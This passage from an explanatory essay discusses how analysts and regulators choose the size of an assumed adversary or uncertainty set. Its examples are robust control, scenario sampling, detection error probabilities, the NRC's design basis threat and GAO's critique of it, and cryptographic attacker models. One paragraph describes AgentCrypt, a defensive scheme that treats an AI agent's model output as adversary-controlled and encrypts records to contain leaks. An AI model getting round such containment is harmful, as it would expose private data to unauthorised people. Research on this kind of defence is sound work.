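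When the assumption was right, the exact portfolios did best, but their chance of a loss was at most 2–3% lower. The budget portfolios were usually too cautious. Bertsimas and colleagues then altered every return at random by up to 1%, and the exact portfolios' chance of a loss rose by as much as 5–6%. With changes of up to 2%, at least one of the robust methods beat the exact portfolios every time. Even changes of up to 5% hardly affected the budget portfolios. But these changes were random, and an opponent who could choose which returns to distort might do much more damage with changes of up to 1%.

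### A guarantee that covers 91% of cases

A guarantee over an uncertainty set doesn't cover anything outside it. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2007) gives an example in which the controller with the stronger guarantee is much more likely to fail.

Two numbers describe the plant in their example. The first, *p*, determines whether a disturbance dies away (*p* negative) or grows (*p* positive) when the plant is left on its own. The second, *q*, describes how strongly the plant responds to the controller. The best estimates are *p* = −10 and *q* = 20, and the designer allows each to be wrong by up to 17. The uncertainty set is then a square in which *p* runs from −27 to 7 and *q* from 3 to 37.

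Controller A keeps the loop stable if *p* is less than both 10 and 3*q*. Controller B keeps it stable if *p* is less than 2*q*. The hardest case in the box is the corner where *p* = 7 and *q* = 3. Controller A passes there, because 7 is less than both 10 and 9, so it keeps the loop stable everywhere in the box. Controller B fails there, because 7 is more than 6, but it fails only in a triangle at that corner with an area of 0.25 out of 1,156, or about 0.02% of the box. A designer who insists on stability in the worst case has to choose A.

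To compare the actual risks, Chen and colleagues suppose that *p* and *q* vary independently and follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 10 and 5. The box extends 1.7 standard deviations on either side of the best estimate for *p* and 3.4 for *q*, so it covers 0.911 × 0.999, or about 91%, of cases.

Controller A fails whenever *p* reaches 10, which is two standard deviations above its average. This happens 2.28% of the time, and the requirement that *p* be less than 3*q* adds less than 0.01 percentage points. Controller B fails when *p* − 2*q* reaches zero. That quantity has an average of −50 and a standard deviation of

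$$\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2\times 5^2} \approx 14.14,$$

so zero is about 3.54 standard deviations above the average, and B fails about 0.0203% of the time. Controller A therefore fails about 112 times as often as B.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the box in which it fails | 0 | 0.02% |
| Chance of failure, inside or outside the box | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| Largest error in *p* and *q* that it is sure to withstand | 17.5 | 16.7 |

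The difference arises because A has a fixed limit on *p* just outside the box. B has no such limit, so it can cope with a large *p* as long as *q* is large too.

The example shows that this can happen, but it may not be typical, because Chen and colleagues chose the controllers and the box themselves. The worst-case margins in the table's last row are also nearly equal, at 17.5 for A and 16.7 for B. A passes the worst-case test and B fails only because the box extends 17 from its centre. If it extended 16.5, both controllers would pass, and the designer would be free to choose B. In Chen and colleagues' second example, the margins are again close, at 49.6 and 46.4. The box covers 99% of cases, and A fails about 22,000 times as often as B.

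Enlarging the box would protect against more cases but could never cover them all. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of plants and controllers, any controller that is safe over a finite range becomes unsafe at some value outside it. Some physical quantities also have no natural limit at which to end the range. In their model of a draining tank, for instance, one coefficient grows without bound as the tank empties.

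In the companion paper *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2006) recommend plotting the share of cases a controller handles against the size of the box. The plot shows whether performance falls gently or sharply beyond the guaranteed range. Designers also need to know how much probability each box contains, but Chen et al. point out that they generally don't.

If an opponent chooses *p* and *q*, the bell curves no longer matter. An opponent who can choose any point in the box, but none outside it, will always defeat controller B and never defeat A. If the opponent can also raise *p* to 10, it will always defeat A as well.

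### Drawing cases at random

Data can help set the size of the uncertainty set. In the scenario approach, the designer draws cases at random, from records or a simulator, and looks for the best design that works in all of them. The sample is then the uncertainty set. If it is large enough, the design will probably also work in nearly all the cases the designer didn't draw.

Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, give a bound on how many cases are enough:

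$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + n\right).$$

Here ε is the share of future cases in which the designer will tolerate failure, β is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee false, and *n* is the number of settings the designer can adjust. The bound applies to convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable.

Suppose the designer has ten settings, tolerates failure in 1% of cases, and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of an unlucky sample. The bound is 200 × (13.82 + 10), so the designer needs 4,764 cases. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) uses a tighter bound, which lowers the number to 3,610. Reducing the tolerated failure rate adds far more cases than increasing confidence does. Under the first bound, accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unlucky sample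 would save only 1,382 of the 4,764 cases, while tolerating failure in only 0.1% of cases would require ten times as many.

Checking a finished design takes fewer cases than choosing its settings, because the chosen settings are fitted to the sample and will naturally do well on it. Chen and Zhou showed that 1,375 random tests without a failure are enough to conclude, with the same one-in-a-million chance of error, that a finished design fails in no more than 1% of cases.

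A practical advantage of the scenario approach is that the designer has to be able to draw cases but doesn't need a formula for how likely each one is. Zieglmeier and colleagues draw theirs from a controller's past prediction errors. In tests on models of a Boeing 747 and two connected water tanks, their controllers broke their operating limits significantly less often than a standard version did.

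The guarantee assumes that the sampled cases are independent and that future cases come from the same distribution. An opponent who chooses the next case breaks this assumption and can keep using the few cases that defeat the design. Sampling from records of past attacks helps only if future attackers behave like past ones, and adaptive attackers do not.

A designer can still sample the things that chance decides. For example, the designer of a power grid could draw weather conditions at random and require the grid to survive the worst sabotage an opponent could carry out in each. The probability guarantee then covers the weather, but the designer has to justify the assumed limits on the saboteur separately.

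### Including what the data cannot rule out

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use the available data to set the size of the uncertainty. They start from a reference model, which is the analyst's best estimate, and admit only alternatives that the data could not easily tell apart from it. There is little reason to plan for an alternative that would have left obvious traces in the data.

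They measure this with the detection error probability. Suppose a statistician sees some data and uses a standard test to judge whether the reference model or the alternative produced it. The test can go wrong in two ways, and the detection error probability is the average of the two error rates:

$$\mathrm{DEP} = \tfrac12\Big[P_{\text{reference}}(\text{choose alternative}) + P_{\text{alternative}}(\text{choose reference})\Big].$$

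An error probability of 0.5 means that the statistician can do no better than chance, while a value near zero means that the two models are easy to tell apart. The analyst picks a threshold, such as 0.2, and includes the alternative models whose error probability is at least that high.

For example, suppose the reference model is a fair coin. With 100 tosses and a threshold of 0.2, the analyst must allow for a coin with a probability of heads as high as about 58%. With 10,000 tosses, the limit falls to about 50.8%. So more data leads to a smaller set.

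Pouzo and Presno (2015), in *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia*, used this method to judge whether lenders' fears were reasonable. Argentina had historically defaulted on its debt in about 3% of years, but lenders charged it far more interest than that rate seemed to justify. Its bonds paid an average of 8.15 percentage points more than safe ones, while a model in which lenders fully trusted their forecasts of Argentina's economy produced a gap of only 5.01 points. Pouzo and Presno matched the actual gap by supposing that lenders feared their forecasts were wrong and planned for a worse economy. Those lenders behaved as if the chance of default in the next quarter averaged 2.2%, when it was really 0.9%.

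The detection error probability between the lenders' feared model and their reference model was 0.313, above the threshold of 0.2 that Pouzo and Presno took from earlier work, so by this standard the lenders' fears were not excessive. Pouzo and Presno calculated the probability from simulated histories of 240 quarters, to make it comparable with other studies. Their real data covered only 74 quarters, over which the two models would have been even harder to tell apart. Lowering the probability to 0.2 would take about 700 quarters, or 175 years, of data.

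The threshold is a convention, however. Pouzo and Presno mention studies of other financial puzzles that needed error probabilities of only 10–12%, which a threshold of 0.2 would have excluded. The result also depends on the choice of test. Because most defaults happen when the economy is doing badly, they also tried a measure that focuses on the lowest tenth of economic output. By that measure, about 430 to 580 quarters would be enough to tell the models apart, depending on the threshold.

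An analyst can avoid relying on a single threshold by repeating the analysis with several. In *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, Bonhomme and Weidner (2018) use Hansen and Sargent's method to decide how wrong an economic model might be, and produce a different estimate for each error probability. One application is a Mexican programme that pays families whose children attend school. They examine how the programme's predicted effects would change if taking part carried a stigma the model left out.

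Detection error probabilities are better suited to mistakes about nature than to opponents. Years of data without attacks may rule out many models of normal use, but they can't show what an attack would look like. An opponent who knows about the test can also behave normally while the analyst collects data. The set of plausible models then shrinks as the data accumulate, even though an attack is no less likely.

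### Plotting the cost of a larger set

A confidence level or an error threshold doesn't take account of what the protection costs. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-case sensitivity*, introduced a measure that does: the rate at which a design's worst-case expected cost rises as the uncertainty set begins to grow from nothing. For a design *x* and a small set of size ε,

$$\text{worst-case cost} \;\approx\; \text{expected cost}(x) \;+\; g(\varepsilon)\,S(x),$$

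where *S*(*x*) is the sensitivity and *g* is a function that depends on the kind of set. With the sets in the next example, *g*(ε) is simply ε.

Suppose plan X has a loss of 2 with a probability of 80% and 42 with a probability of 20%, so its expected loss is 10. Plan Y has a loss of 8 with a probability of 60% and 18 with a probability of 40%, so its expected loss is 12. If an adversary can move up to ε of the probability from the smaller loss to the larger one, the worst-case expected losses are 10 + 40ε for plan X and 12 + 10ε for plan Y. Plan X is better if ε is below about 0.067, and plan Y is better if it is above. The analyst can therefore choose between the plans without knowing ε exactly, as long as they know whether it is above or below this threshold.

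In this example, the sensitivity is the gap between the best and worst outcomes. For another common family of sets, it is the standard deviation of the loss. The kind of set therefore determines which weakness the analysis measures.

In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), Gotoh and colleagues criticise making the uncertainty set just large enough to contain the truth with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. People choose these levels without regard to the data or the purpose of the decision, so there is no reason to expect good results. Gotoh and colleagues suggest solving the problem for many sizes of set and plotting each solution's expected cost against its sensitivity. The decision-maker can then see where further protection starts to add a lot to the expected cost.

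Sometimes protection greatly reduces performance whatever size of uncertainty is chosen, in which case it may be better to change the system. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a business that must order stock without knowing the demand. A contract that lets it return unsold goods makes its costs less sensitive to a bad forecast and improves the trade-off between cost and robustness.

Worst-case sensitivity measures how fast the worst-case loss grows for small departures from the reference model. A state-level team attacking a service built to withstand casual misusers is a large departure, so the sensitivity may be a poor guide to what such a team could do. The analyst would have to calculate the full worst-case loss for a departure of that size.

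### When the assumed size is slightly wrong

If the cost curve is smooth, a small mistake about the size of the set has a small effect. But some problems have a cliff. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study an analyst who must work out which of two sources, *p* or *q*, produced some data. An adversary may have corrupted the data by shifting up to ε of the probability from some symbols to others. In their main example, each source produces a stream of three symbols:

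| Symbol | Probability from *p* | Probability from *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ − 10ε | ½ |
| 2 | ½ + 8ε | ½ |
| 3 | 2ε | 0 |

Without corruption, a single 3 proves that the data came from *p*. But an adversary who can shift the full ε can remove half of the 3s from *p*'s data or add the same number to *q*'s. 3s then appear at a rate of ε whichever source produced the data, so they are useless as evidence. The analyst has to rely on the slight differences in how often 1 and 2 appear.

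Suppose ε is one in a million, but the analyst assumes that the adversary can shift only 0.9 in a million. The analyst tunes the test accordingly, expecting at least 1.1 threes per million symbols from *p* and at most 0.9 from *q*. If the source is *q* and the adversary shifts the full one in a million, the true rate is 1.0, halfway between these bounds. The standard test, which compares how likely the data would be under each source, treats this rate as very weak evidence for *p*. The 1s and 2s correctly favor *q*, but even more weakly.

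More data doesn't help, because each new symbol on average adds more weight to the wrong answer. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong verdict approaches 100% as the data accumulates, and the 10% underestimate here is enough to cause this under their formula. A more general form of the result holds even when the underestimate is a vanishingly small fraction of ε. The same kind of failure occurs if the adversary can only add false data or only delete true data.

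If the analyst assumes too much corruption, the test still works but needs more data. Suppose the adversary can shift only 0.9 in a million and the analyst assumes 1.0. The analyst then loses the useful evidence in the 3s. By the formulas of Vallinayagam and colleagues, the test needs roughly 16 billion symbols instead of about 100 million, up to a constant factor that applies to both figures. The analyst therefore needs more than 150 times as much data to guard against about 11% more corruption.

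An analyst who knows only that the corruption lies within some range should therefore tune the test to the top of that range. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that this is the best worst-case choice, and that not knowing the true level within the range does not further increase the data needed. Overestimating the corruption may mean the test needs more data than the analyst can collect, but underestimating it can make the test wrong in ways the analyst may not notice.

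Small mistakes are sometimes harmless. Corruption that is very small compared with the difference between the two sources hardly affects how much data the analyst needs. Raising the corruption level by about ε² or less also changes the amount of data needed by no more than a constant factor. But if ε is one in a million, ε² is one in a trillion, and few analysts could estimate an adversary's power that precisely.

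It matters little whether the adversary adapts to the data. An adversary who sees all the data before deciding what to corrupt is about as powerful as one who must decide in advance but can corrupt slightly more. Seeing the data first adds little because the analyst has already prepared for the worst corruption of a given size. Adaptive attackers have broken many published defences, but those defences had faced only particular attacks.

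Like Chen and colleagues, Vallinayagam and colleagues built their example to show that a problem can occur. Many pairs of sources have no such sharp change. An analyst can check for one by repeating the calculation with a slightly larger ε. If the required data or the best design changes sharply, the estimate of the adversary's strength needs better evidence or a wider margin.

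## Setting an official threat level: the method of nuclear security

Nuclear regulators have no record of attacks on power plants comparable to an investor's record of past returns, but they still have to tell plant owners how strong an attack the guards must be able to stop. They do this with a design basis threat, an official description of the adversary that a facility must be able to defeat. It covers details such as the number of attackers, their skills and equipment, and whether an employee is helping them. The description works like an uncertainty set, because the owner has to protect the plant against every adversary that fits it. Stronger adversaries are mainly the government's responsibility.

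The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives step-by-step guidance on setting an official threat level in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). Governments don't have to follow it, but many use it in their own regulations.

### Five tasks

The work begins with a national threat assessment, in which intelligence agencies, the police, the nuclear regulator and others pool what they know about possible adversaries' motives, intentions and capabilities, including credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Officials then turn the assessment into a design basis threat in five tasks: they screen the adversaries, collate their attributes, adjust these for policy, tailor them to the site and finalise the result.

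In the screening, officials drop adversaries who couldn't cause unacceptable radiological harm, or who seem to have no motive or intention to do so. The IAEA advises caution about dropping a highly capable adversary only because they seem to lack a motive, since the evidence about motives may be weak. Officials should also record why they dropped each adversary, so they can reconsider if new information arrives.

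They may not drop an adversary on the grounds that existing defences would stop it. The IAEA has good reason for this rule, because someone could later remove a defence if no adversary on the list requires it. Suppose the developer of the screening service removes the persistent group from the list because strict screening already stops it. A year later, a new manager notices that strict screening turns away many honest pharmacists, finds no adversary on the list who makes it necessary, and switches to light screening. The group can now misuse the service. An operator could remove a fence or a guard post by the same reasoning.

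The second task is to sort the remaining adversaries into types, such as criminals or extremists, and describe what each type can do. Each description has to combine traits that could occur together in a real adversary. Officials shouldn't combine the largest group, the best equipment and the most secretive planning from three different adversaries, because a large group is harder to hide than a small one. Combining extremes this way gives more assurance, but the owner pays for protection against an adversary who probably can't exist.

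But it is hard to judge which traits go together, and an official who wants a weaker adversary can always call a combination far-fetched. The IAEA limits this by asking for attack scenarios that cover all credible combinations of the listed traits, including an insider working with outsiders and a cyber-attack in support of a physical one.

In the third task, officials take policy into account. They may make the adversary stronger to allow for uncertain intelligence, to keep the defences adequate as threats change, or to cover threats about which they have little information. They may also weigh a facility's benefits, the harm a successful attack would do and the cost of preventing one, and compare this cost with what society spends on protecting other dangerous materials, such as chemicals and explosives. The IAEA notes that conservatism usually raises the assumed threat level, while cost-benefit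 considerations may lower it. For a new facility, a government may assume a stronger adversary than current intelligence suggests, because adding protection later can cost more.

In the fourth task, officials adapt the adversary to the site's location, its design and any local threats. Finally, they invite comments from other authorities and the operators, and one designated authority takes responsibility for the result. The IAEA suggests reviewing it about every 12 to 18 months.

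Using a design basis threat takes money and expertise. The operator has to work out how the described adversary might attack, design a defence and convince the regulator that it would work. The IAEA therefore recommends the method mainly for facilities where an attack could do severe harm. For less dangerous materials, a regulator can write a simpler threat statement, keep it confidential and give operators a list of required measures. This is cheaper, but the measures don't fit each site as closely, and the regulator gets less assurance that they are sufficient.

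### Threats above the operator's responsibility

Even a power company with capable guards can't fight an army, so the IAEA asks each state to choose a level of adversary capability above which the state has the main responsibility for protecting the facility. The design basis threat stays below this level. The state still has to include stronger adversaries in its own contingency plans, often with some help from the operator.

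The United States adopted a rule setting a limit of this kind in 1967, before it had a design basis threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), the rule means plant owners do not have to defend against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, interprets this to mean attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

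A threat above the line can still affect how engineers design a plant. The commission considers a deliberate airliner crash beyond what private guards can prevent, and leaves active defence against it to the military and other federal bodies. But it requires all plants to have plans for limiting the damage from large fires and explosions. Since 2009 it has also required designers of new reactors to show that, after such a crash, the core would stay cooled or the containment building would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would remain safe.

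### The American revision of 2003

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote its design basis threat for the country's 103 operating commercial nuclear power plants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the commission did this in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). The report is unusually informative about how officials choose an adversary, even though the details of the threat remain secret.

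The commission's threat assessment staff started with a screening tool they had been developing since 1999. They first excluded features already in the design basis threat and those more typical of a foreign military than of terrorists. For each remaining feature, they considered which groups had used it, how often, against what sort of target and how easily others could get it. They also considered whether it had appeared in stable countries or only in countries at war, where attackers can organise more easily.

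The staff had very little intelligence about nuclear plants in particular, so they had to extrapolate from other attacks. They recommended a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but decided that a bigger group would more likely be caught before it attacked. They also limited how much each attacker could carry, since a heavy load would slow them down. Both decisions follow the logic of credible combinations. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information that contradicted the staff's interpretation, but stressed how uncertain it was.

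In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state authorities. The industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to several parts of it. The staff revised the draft while continuing to analyse intelligence, and in April the commissioners made their own changes.

| Feature of the adversary | Industry's objection to the draft | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
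|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None that GAO reports | An increase | Accepted |
| Size of a vehicle bomb | Improbably large, and more than some sites could protect against | An increase, but only to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Some too costly to defend against, or typical of a foreign enemy | A longer list than before, without several weapons in the draft | Removed two more |
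| Help from an employee | No cost-effective defence against an active, violent insider | Active or passive help | Accepted, but plants could use staff vetting to reduce the likelihood of active help |
| Weight carried | None that GAO reports | A limit for each attacker | Lowered the limit |

The industry gave figures for some of its objections. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. Defending against an active, violent insider would cost $2 million to $8 million for equipment and another $5 million a year for staff.

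Commission officials told GAO that the staff had changed the draft after further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable, not because the industry objected. There is some evidence for this. The staff kept the violent insider despite the industry's figures, and kept a weapon the industry wanted removed, because terrorists had used it widely for decades. But GAO found that the staff had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. The staff chose the smaller vehicle bomb partly on the grounds that the larger one would not be "reasonable or practical" to include. That is a judgement about what plants should have to defend against, whereas the staff were supposed to be estimating what terrorists might do. GAO concluded that the process had created an opportunity for influence and had made it look as if the industry had dictated the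 changes, but did not conclude that the industry had done so.

### What a private guard force can reasonably face

The commissioners, unlike the staff, were entitled to decide how much a private company should have to defend against. GAO accepted this but objected that they had no explicit criteria for deciding.

The staff had concluded that terrorists could plausibly use the two weapons that the commissioners removed. The document summarising the commissioners' changes gave no reason for removing them, but the written votes gave several. One commissioner considered the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States, which would make defending against them the government's responsibility. Another agreed that their use had become more likely but wanted the staff to study whether private guards could reasonably face them. A third, who wanted to keep them, told GAO that defending against one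 of the weapons seemed affordable.

These tests can give different answers. A weapon may be typical of an army but cheap to defend against, or common among criminals but very expensive to stop. Without an agreed test, or an agreed way to weigh several, nobody could predict what the commissioners would decide about the next weapon, or check whether they had treated similar weapons alike. The commissioners asked their lawyers for a paper on what makes an attack the work of an enemy, but the lawyers wrote an analysis, not a document for the commissioners to approve.

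According to the Congressional Research Service, the commission described the new design basis threat as the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law. "Reasonable" could refer to the guards' legal powers, their skill or the owner's budget. The commission explained that guards have to keep attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment but don't have to "defeat" the attackers, because that might require offensive tactics that the law forbids private forces to use.

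### What the plants spent and how much anyone tested

The Nuclear Energy Institute estimated in June 2004 that the industry had spent over $1.2 billion on security since September 2001, or about $18 million per site. These figures include other measures ordered after the attacks as well as the 2003 revision, so they overstate the cost of defending against the stronger adversary. Plants added barriers, detection equipment and guards, and some did more than the commission required.

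The commission checks the result with mock attacks, in which a trained red team tries to reach a plant's vital equipment. By November 2005 it had tested 20 of the 65 sites under the new rules, and it reported that sites had generally performed well. GAO observed inspections at two sites and judged one site's first performance "at best questionable". That site spent another $37 million over the next six months and then passed a second inspection. GAO concluded that it was too early to say whether all the sites could withstand the adversary described in the new threat.

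Some inspections probably tested guards against a weaker adversary than the design basis threat describes. GAO saw lapses that might have given guards hints about the planned attack, and sites knew the inspection date 8 to 12 weeks ahead. Guards might not get such hints or warning before a real attack. The exercises also didn't directly test the police and other outside agencies, whose help a plant would need if an attack exceeded the design basis threat.

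The mock attackers must normally stay within the numbers, equipment and tactics in the official description. GAO warned that a plant's ability to resist an attack depends largely on how closely the attack resembles the one described. The commission had recently approved a voluntary extra test, with a stronger adversary, for plants that clearly succeeded against their first two mock attacks. Such a test can show how a defence performs beyond the required level, as Chen, Zhou and Aravena's plots do for a controller.

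Tests were still finding problems years later. In 2012 the commission ran 23 such inspections and found deficiencies in 11, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most were minor, but in one exercise the attackers simulated damage to a complete set of targeted equipment.

### The commission's reply and its critics

The commission rejected any suggestion that its decisions were arbitrary. In a reply that GAO printed, the commission's executive director wrote that the commissioners had followed the law and long-standing policy, and that their votes and instructions to staff explained the decisions well enough. The director added that detailed criteria might restrict the commissioners' judgement too much. GAO answered that it wanted only general criteria, and that the voting record showed commissioners applying different criteria.

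On the industry's role, the commission said it had deliberately analysed intelligence and gathered comments at the same time to strengthen security faster after September 2001. It had since gone back to its usual practice of drafting first and then asking for comments. Speed was a legitimate concern, since the Department of Energy, which protects nuclear weapons sites, took almost two years to replace its own outdated design basis threat, and GAO's *Nuclear Security* recommended that the department reconsider how it made such policy. But the commission issued its revision only a month before the department did, so combining the two steps doesn't seem to have saved much time.

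The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to the standard itself. In a 2006 letter to the commission's chairman, it complained that the commission had based the threat on what it thought private guards could handle instead of on what terrorists could do. POGO pointed out that private guards also protect the Department of Energy's weapons sites, where they must be prepared to face a much stronger adversary. It asked the commission to specify what would be too much for a private force.

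The commission considers comparisons with weapons sites invalid, because stealing a weapon could do far more harm than sabotaging a power plant, and because thieves have to get out as well as in. These are good reasons for protecting weapons sites more heavily, but they don't answer POGO's point about what private guards can do. If guards at one site can handle a stronger adversary, the limit at another site must come from something other than the guards' ability, such as the cost or the expected harm, and the commission could have said so. GAO also found that the department generally assumed a stronger adversary than the commission did, even at sites where the danger was also radiological sabotage.

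### What changed afterwards

The commission largely accepted GAO's advice about the staff. Its threat assessment section must now give senior managers an initial assessment before it can take responsibility for any outside comments, and a different branch evaluates those comments first. GAO recorded the recommendation as implemented.

GAO also marked its recommendation about explicit criteria as implemented after the commission published a new rule in March 2007. Among other changes, the rule added cyber-attacks to the design basis threat and clarified that the 1967 exemption concerned attacks typical of foreign militaries. This settled part of the question, but GAO's follow-up describes no similar test for what else would be unreasonable to ask of a private guard force, which the original recommendation had also covered.

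Disagreement about the level continued. In January 2009, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the commission's staff proposed giving the adversary more capabilities. The commissioners split two to two, with one seat vacant, so the proposal failed.

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a much broader rewrite of its security rules, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), meant to reduce the burden on operators, where appropriate, while keeping security adequate. In its announcement, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, the agency promised to replace prescriptive requirements with a performance-based system that addresses "credible risks". The Union of Concerned Scientists sharply criticizes the plan in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), because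 it believes the changes would weaken protection to save reactor owners money.

Even some supporters of nuclear power want more openness. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* (September 2026), Judi Greenwald, president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, welcomed many of the commission's recent proposals but urged it to publish what its staff send to the commissioners and how the commissioners vote.

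### Separating the estimate from the decision

The 2003 revision mixed the question of what an adversary might be able to do with the question of how much of that a particular owner should have to defend against. The second question also depends on cost, the law and who else could provide protection. Plant owners know a lot about the cost of defences, and the IAEA advises governments to consult them about it. But owners also save money if the official adversary is weak, so their views on cost shouldn't influence the estimate of what terrorists can do.

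Mixing the questions also makes later mistakes more likely. Suppose officials leave a weapon out of the design basis threat because defending against it would cost $7 million per site. Anyone who reads only the final description may assume that attackers don't have the weapon. If somebody invents a defence that costs $100,000, nobody has an obvious reason to reconsider. Officials could instead record separately their estimate that attackers could plausibly have the weapon and their decision that plants need not defend against it at the current price. They would then have a reason to revisit the decision if a cheaper defence appeared, and the estimate if they received new intelligence.

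The IAEA's method makes this mistake possible, because in the third task officials change the description of the adversary to allow for costs. A government can avoid it by saving a copy of the description from the end of the second task and recording each later change with its reason.

Publishing the criteria for the decision lets outsiders check whether officials apply them consistently, even if the threat itself stays secret. But a precise spending limit might help an adversary work out what the plants have left unprotected, as in Brown and Cox's example of the attacker who reads the experts' ranking. General criteria reveal less, and they leave the commissioners much of the discretion they wanted to keep. Officials might state, for instance, that they will compare the cost of a defence with the harm it would prevent, and that owners need not use force that the law does not allow them.

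The developer of the screening service could divide the work in the same way. Analysts who don't answer to the sales team would estimate what the state-level team could do. Managers would then decide whether to defend against it, using criteria they had written beforehand. They might reasonably decide not to because the marginal harm is small, but they should record that reason rather than write that no such team exists. They would also have to ask who, if anyone, is responsible for the adversaries they leave out. US federal agencies have agreed to deal with threats above a nuclear plant's design basis, but leaving a foreign intelligence service out of a software company's threat model doesn't make any government responsible for stopping it.

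## Grading attackers in cryptography and computer security

Cryptographers argue much less than nuclear regulators do about how strong an adversary to assume, because they can often defend against a far stronger attacker at almost no extra cost. Nuclear plants have to spend money to defend against each capability that regulators add.

### The enemy knows the design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of it. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the key, a short secret that the users can change. Many people use the same design, so sooner or later somebody will sell it, lose it or take a device apart. Users can replace a stolen key in seconds, but a new design may mean replacing every device. Honest users lose almost nothing under this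 assumption, and they benefit if outsiders study the published design and find mistakes.

An attacker who knows the design can still try every key, so cryptographers also assume a limit on the attacker's computing power. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tested a billion billion values every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the time this search takes but hardly slows encryption for the user.

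Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that hiding messages completely from an attacker with unlimited computing power requires a secret key at least as long as the messages. Before sending a one-gigabyte film, the sender would have to deliver a gigabyte of key by some other safe route. Most cryptography therefore assumes that the attacker's computing power is limited and, usually without proof, that the attacker has no shortcut that avoids trying a huge number of keys.

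### Letting the attacker ask questions

Cryptographers define security with a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, a referee encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The attacker's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac12\right|,$$

and the method is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power gets more than a negligible advantage. Stronger versions of the game add affordances.

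| Attacker | What the attacker may ask for | Methods that now fail |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper | Nothing | Those whose output reveals something about the message |
| Chosen-plaintext | The encryption of any message | Those that always encrypt the same message in the same way |
| Chosen-ciphertext | Also the decryption of any encrypted message except the one in the game | Those that let the attacker alter an encrypted message with predictable results |

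Real systems have given attackers a limited version of the last affordance, even though letting someone get messages decrypted seems absurdly generous. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that error messages from some web servers revealed whether a doctored message had decrypted into the proper form. Around a million such answers were enough to uncover a secret. A common protection adds only a 16-byte tag to each message so that the recipient can detect changes.

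The same approach can protect data from an unreliable AI agent. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an adversary effectively controls everything the agent's language model writes. A separate program encrypts each record before the agent passes it on, so only authorised people can read it. If the agent confuses two employees called Aron and Aaron and fetches the wrong salary, the manager who receives it has no key to decrypt it. Across 914 test scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84%, and the data stayed private in all of them. However, the guarantee covers only data that somebody has tagged with an access policy.

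Protection is more restrictive when the agent has to calculate something from several records. By default, only people entitled to read every record may see the result, so an analyst could not see an industry average without permission to read each company's figures. Karthikeyan and colleagues relax this rule with approved tools for particular calculations, so somebody has to decide which calculations are safe to approve.

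### When the attacker takes part in the calculation

Suppose two hospitals want to count the patients they have in common without showing each other their lists. They can do this with secure computation, a family of methods that let parties who distrust each other calculate a joint result. Each hospital has to treat the other as a possible adversary.

A semi-honest adversary follows the instructions but studies everything it receives for clues about the other party's private data. A malicious adversary may send anything. In 2007 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but afraid of getting caught. A method that is secure against a covert adversary must catch cheating with at least a stated probability, ε.

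One standard method requires more computation when the attacker is assumed to be stronger. The first hospital scrambles the calculation and sends it to the second, which works through it without seeing the first hospital's data. If the first hospital is semi-honest, one scrambled copy is enough. If it cheats, it could instead scramble a calculation that reveals the second hospital's list. To guard against this, the second hospital can ask for *s* copies, open and inspect all but one, and use the last. A sender who corrupts one copy escapes detection with probability 1/*s*, so ε is 1 − 1/*s*.

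Stopping a malicious adversary this way would take an enormous number of copies. In 2013 Lindell published a better method, in which the receiver opens a random selection of the copies and uses the rest. The sender can cheat successfully only by guessing exactly which copies the receiver will open, so with *s* copies the chance of success is about 1 in 2ˢ.

| Adversary | Scrambled copies | Chance that cheating succeeds |
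|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | 1 | No protection against cheating |
| Covert | 2 | 50% |
| Covert | 10 | 10% |
| Malicious | 40 | About one in a trillion |

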